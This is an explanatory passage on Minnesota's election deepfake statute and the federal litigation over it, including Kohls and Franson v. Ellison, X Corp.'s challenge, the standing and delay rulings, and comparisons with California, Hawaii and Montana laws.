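The speech objection depends mainly on whether the ban is constitutional, but the severity of the penalty also matters. Justice Peterson, dissenting in part in *Scheibel v. Pavlak*, argued that the threat of losing an office could chill political speech as much as the threat of ruinous libel damages. Franson swore in the complaint that other Republicans had already "tamped down on social media" out of concern about the law. She also fears a politically motivated prosecution. Forfeiture requires a criminal conviction, so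 an opponent's lawsuit for an injunction could not trigger it. An election contest like the one against Pavlak might be another route to losing office, since section 211B.18 now mentions elections "set aside" for a violation of section 609.771.

Her lawyers go further in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute web page about the case, and write that the provision "appears completely unique". That is wrong as a description of Minnesota law, because the state has attached the loss of office to campaign offences for more than a century. The House also removed Pavlak over a false printed claim without a criminal conviction. The provision may be unique among deepfake laws. The two California laws that Kohls challenged rely on civil remedies, and Texas's 2019 law provides for jail and a fine, but none of the three takes away an office.

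### Use of the law so far

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone under section 609.771, and no candidate appears to have lost a nomination or office because of it. In X Corp.'s separate challenge to the law, Attorney General Keith Ellison has argued that the social media company faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. His argument is consistent with the absence of known cases, but it concerns only one company and does not bar county attorneys from prosecuting candidates.

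Two complaints during the 2026 campaign would have been hard to turn into a forfeiture of a nomination or office. In April, a Lakeville city council member and a former state senator objected to a text message attacking Adam Schwarze, a Republican Senate candidate, with an apparently AI-generated picture of him beside Nikki Haley. Legislators who had worked on the law considered the picture a caricature and too unrealistic to count as a deepfake, according to FOX 9's *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026).

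Selvig (2026), in *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*, reported that in June Lt. Gov. Peggy Flanagan, then running for the US Senate, criticised a North Star Dawn PAC advertisement over an alleged AI deepfake of her. Even if the advertisement broke the law, the PAC had no nomination to forfeit, and a rival Senate candidate who had approved it would have been running for federal office.

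## What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether section 609.771 is constitutional. Judge Laura Provinzino is hearing two federal lawsuits in Minnesota that raise the question, one by X Corp. and the other by Kohls and Franson. The rulings so far concern who may challenge the law and how soon they must act. The state can still enforce the law.

### The video and the repost

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". On 26 July 2024, he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". The video runs just under two minutes and mixes the fake narration with clips of real speeches. On YouTube, Kohls put "PARODY" in the title and disclosed that the video was digitally edited.

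Elon Musk, who owns X, posted the video there without a label and drew more than 100 million views, according to the plaintiffs' complaint. Franson reposted Musk's version on 27 July to about 14,700 followers, also without a label. She later swore that she knew Harris had not spoken the words, that Harris had not consented, and that she wanted to harm Harris's chances. Those admissions cover most of the offence. The main remaining question is whether a reasonable person would have believed the video.

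Gov. Gavin Newsom of California promised to outlaw such videos and signed two bills in September. Kohls sued there at once and says research for that case led him to Minnesota's law. On 27 September, he and Franson sued Attorney General Keith Ellison and Chad Larson, the attorney for Franson's home county. They argued that section 609.771 violates the First Amendment, both in general and as applied to them, and is too vague to satisfy due process. Two weeks later, they asked for a preliminary injunction to block enforcement while the case continued.

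### Why the parody label mattered

To have standing to challenge a speech law before being charged, a person must intend to say something the law "arguably" prohibits and face a credible threat of prosecution. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), dated 10 January, Provinzino held that Kohls failed this test. Parody, in the constitutional sense, is speech that nobody could reasonably take as fact, so she concluded that the statute's "reasonable person" test excludes it. She also concluded that Kohls's labels identified his videos as parody.

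Franson had shared the same video without the label. The state argued that even this version was too implausible to fool anyone, but Provinzino found that a reasonable person could believe it, citing one of the state's own experts, who had written that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. Provinzino therefore concluded that Franson had standing, but did not find that she had broken the law.

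To establish standing, Kohls had to argue that reasonable people might believe a video he considered obvious satire. The state defends the law on the ground that deepfakes deceive voters, but to contest his standing it had to argue that this video would not deceive them.

On appeal, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Seaton and colleagues, objected that the statute has no parody exception and that legislators had rejected one. The second point is weak because, according to the plaintiffs' own complaint, the rejected exceptions covered only the sexual-deepfake sections of the 2023 bill. A better point was that Kohls sometimes reposts his videos without labels, as he did with the Harris video on X on 30 July 2024. His lawyers had not put this in evidence because, they said, the state had never argued that labels mattered.

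The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, upheld Provinzino's decision on 9 February 2026. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the opinion. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote for the three-judge panel that Kohls's labelled videos "are not deep fakes under the statute". He also rejected Kohls's argument that the law cost him income by deterring people from sharing his work. Users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and Kohls had no evidence that the law had deterred anyone.

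Kohls and Franson (2026), in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that the judges had decided whether the law actually covered Kohls's videos, although standing required only that it arguably did. They also pointed out that a label beside a video cannot change how realistic the video is. This argument is serious because the statute defines a deepfake by the realism of the recording and does not mention captions. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief in support, but the court denied rehearing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

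The ruling gives satirists limited protection. Minnesota courts would try any prosecution, and a federal court's reading of a state statute does not bind them. The Eighth Circuit also did not explain how prominent a label must be. A label can disappear when someone else reposts the video, as it did before the video reached Franson.

### Franson's delay

To get a preliminary injunction, Franson had to show that she would suffer irreparable harm without one. The governor signed the 2023 bill on 26 May 2023, and Franson requested the injunction on 11 October 2024. Provinzino held that this delay of more than 16 months undermined her claim of irreparable harm. She added that Franson had partly caused the harm herself by voting for the bill.

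The Eighth Circuit relied only on the delay. It reviewed Provinzino's decision for abuse of discretion, a standard that gives the trial judge considerable leeway. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Colloton wrote that the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such requests normally involve.

Franson's lawyers said she had no reason to sue in 2023, when there were no federal elections and she was not sharing realistic AI videos about local ones. The court answered that Minnesota did hold state and local elections that year, and that Franson had not said she shared altered videos only about federal races. Part of the court's reasoning is weak. Colloton wrote that Provinzino had found Franson sharing material "as early as 2021" that the law would arguably cover, but the complaint's example from 2021 is a picture of a fake Lego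 set about the attack on the US Capitol, which nobody would mistake for a recording of a real person.

The plaintiffs also slowed the case by agreeing to pause it in the district court during the appeal. Their lawyer told the appeals court that they wanted "guidance" on the constitutional questions. Colloton declined to give any and noted that the case could probably have moved towards a final ruling during the pause. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction, where her delay may matter less, and Kohls can offer new evidence of standing.

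### Whether the 2024 amendments restarted the clock

Franson's lawyers argued that the court should measure her delay from 1 July 2024, when the amendments took effect, which meant she had sued within three months. They said the amendments had extended the covered period and that the threat of losing office had made her injury worse. The Eighth Circuit replied that the amendments "altered only the timing and penalty provisions" and left the basic ban on spreading deepfakes unchanged.

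That description omits that the session law also raised the standard of knowledge to recklessness, a change Provinzino had listed in her order. The omission probably made no difference to Franson, because she and Kohls had conceded in their complaint that the new standard was "irrelevant" to them, as they share such videos knowingly. The change also narrowed the offence, so it gave nobody a new reason to sue.

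Both courts also mistakenly described the convention and absentee-voting periods as additions to the original 90 days before an election, which the legislature had deleted. The mistake did not affect the ruling on delay, but the shorter period before a general election could matter when a court considers whether the ban restricts more speech than necessary.

The amended law applied to Franson's repost on 27 July. The date fell within the covered period on two grounds: absentee voting for the August primary had begun, and the Democratic National Convention was less than 90 days away. Under the 2023 wording, if a primary did not count as "an election", the ban would not have started until 7 August and Franson's repost would have been legal when she made it.

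On that reading, the change in timing turned her repost into a crime, which makes her argument about when the clock started stronger than the Eighth Circuit's answer suggests. Her lawyers told the court that 1 July was the earliest date she could plausibly have broken the law. But she also wanted to keep sharing such videos until election day, and the 2023 law would have banned that from 7 August on any reading, so she had a reason to challenge it before the amendments passed.

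### Forfeiture as a separate claim

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's complaint calls forfeiture "separately unconstitutional" as applied to Franson, but includes this objection in the general free-speech claims. On appeal, Seaton and colleagues cited forfeiture to show that her injury had grown and that political opponents could abuse the law. The rehearing petition mentions it only as background. Neither court decided whether forfeiture would be valid if the rest of the law were constitutional.

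Franson might have avoided the problem of delay by asking the court to block only the forfeiture penalty. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that she was trying to block a ban that had existed since 2023, but the forfeiture penalty did not exist until July 2024. She would still have needed to show that she was likely to win and that a prosecution was likely enough to justify an urgent order.

### X Corp.'s lawsuit

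X Corp. sued Ellison in 2025, claiming the law violates the First and Fourteenth Amendments and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Provinzino paused the constitutional claims while the Eighth Circuit considered Kohls and Franson's appeal, but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

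X asked for a ruling on that claim in August, and on 2 December 2025 Provinzino held that the company lacked standing to bring it. X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes with the intent the offence requires, and its lawyer admitted this, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Provinzino described the company as "agnostic about a user's motivation".

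The reasoning suggests that merely hosting a user's deepfake is not a crime under section 609.771. This gives platforms some reassurance, but less certainty than the exemption that legislators dropped in 2024. A platform that promoted a deepfake to defeat a candidate would not have the same reassurance.

X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026, Law360 reported that Ellison had asked Provinzino to dismiss the new version, again for lack of standing. Provinzino does not appear to have ruled on that request. Kohls and Franson's case is back in the district court, which is holding it for possible coordination with X's, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

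xAI, another Musk company, has had more success against a different Minnesota law, the state's ban on AI-generated fake nude images. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked that ban on 2 October 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order does not affect section 609.771.

### The state's defence

Ellison has defended the law mainly by arguing that nobody has shown a right to challenge it yet. On the constitutional question, his office argued that deepfakes pose a distinct threat to elections and that counterspeech (publicly correcting a falsehood) cannot repair the damage. It also argued that requiring labels would not be enough, because they could make people doubt authentic recordings.

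Some of the state's evidence on counterspeech came from Professor Jeff Hancock, whose expert declaration cited academic articles that did not exist. Hancock admitted that he had used ChatGPT to help draft it and had not checked the citations. Ellison asked to file a corrected version, but Provinzino refused to consider either version and wrote that the errors had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court. Excluding the declaration did not affect the outcome in January 2025, because she did not reach the issues it addressed. The state may need new evidence on counterspeech when she does.

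The main obstacle for the state is *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, a 2014 Eighth Circuit ruling against another Minnesota law, which made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false claims about ballot questions. The court faulted the state for offering no evidence of actual harm and treated counterspeech as a less restrictive remedy. It also held that requiring knowledge or recklessness did not save the law, so the legislature's adoption of the same standard in 2024 is unlikely to save section 609.771 on its own.

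The state's best answer is that a deepfake released late in a campaign, unlike an ordinary false claim, looks like evidence and leaves little time for a reply. That may or may not persuade the Eighth Circuit, which ruled in August 2026 for a group challenging a Minnesota law on false information about voting (*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, 2026). Cox (2026) reported in *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons* that the ruling rested on the First Amendment.

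### Similar laws in other states

Courts elsewhere have ruled on whether such laws are constitutional, and the states have mostly lost. In California, Kohls won a preliminary injunction in October 2024 against AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive election content. Judge John Mendez considered counterspeech a better remedy and noted that people could already sue for defamation. He made the injunction permanent in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove certain deepfakes. He based that decision on Section 230, the claim X could not pursue in Minnesota.

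In January 2026, a federal court in Hawaii blocked the state's law in a case brought by the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. According to Kohls and Franson, the court accepted that the website had standing because the law arguably covered its work. They had wanted the Eighth Circuit to take the same approach.

All three states used a similar test of whether a reasonable person would believe the fake, but the laws differ in ways that could help or hurt Minnesota:

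| Feature | Minnesota | California's AB 2839 | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm a candidate or sway the vote | Required | Not required if harm was reasonably likely | Not required; recklessness about the risk was enough |
| Period before a general election | About 46 days | 120 days | From February of an election year |
| Labels | Not mentioned, but courts have treated labelled parody as outside the law | Satire needed a prominent label | A disclaimer avoided liability |
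| Criminal penalties | Yes | No | Yes |

Minnesota's shorter period and intent requirement narrow its ban, which should help the state. Its criminal penalties, including forfeiture, make the law harder to defend than California's. The law is also weaker because it lacks an express option to publish with a disclaimer, although even a disclosure requirement may not survive a court challenge. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana restricted enforcement of a law that required disclosures on campaign deepfakes (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The judge ruled on First Amendment grounds for a political action committee accused of breaking the law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).
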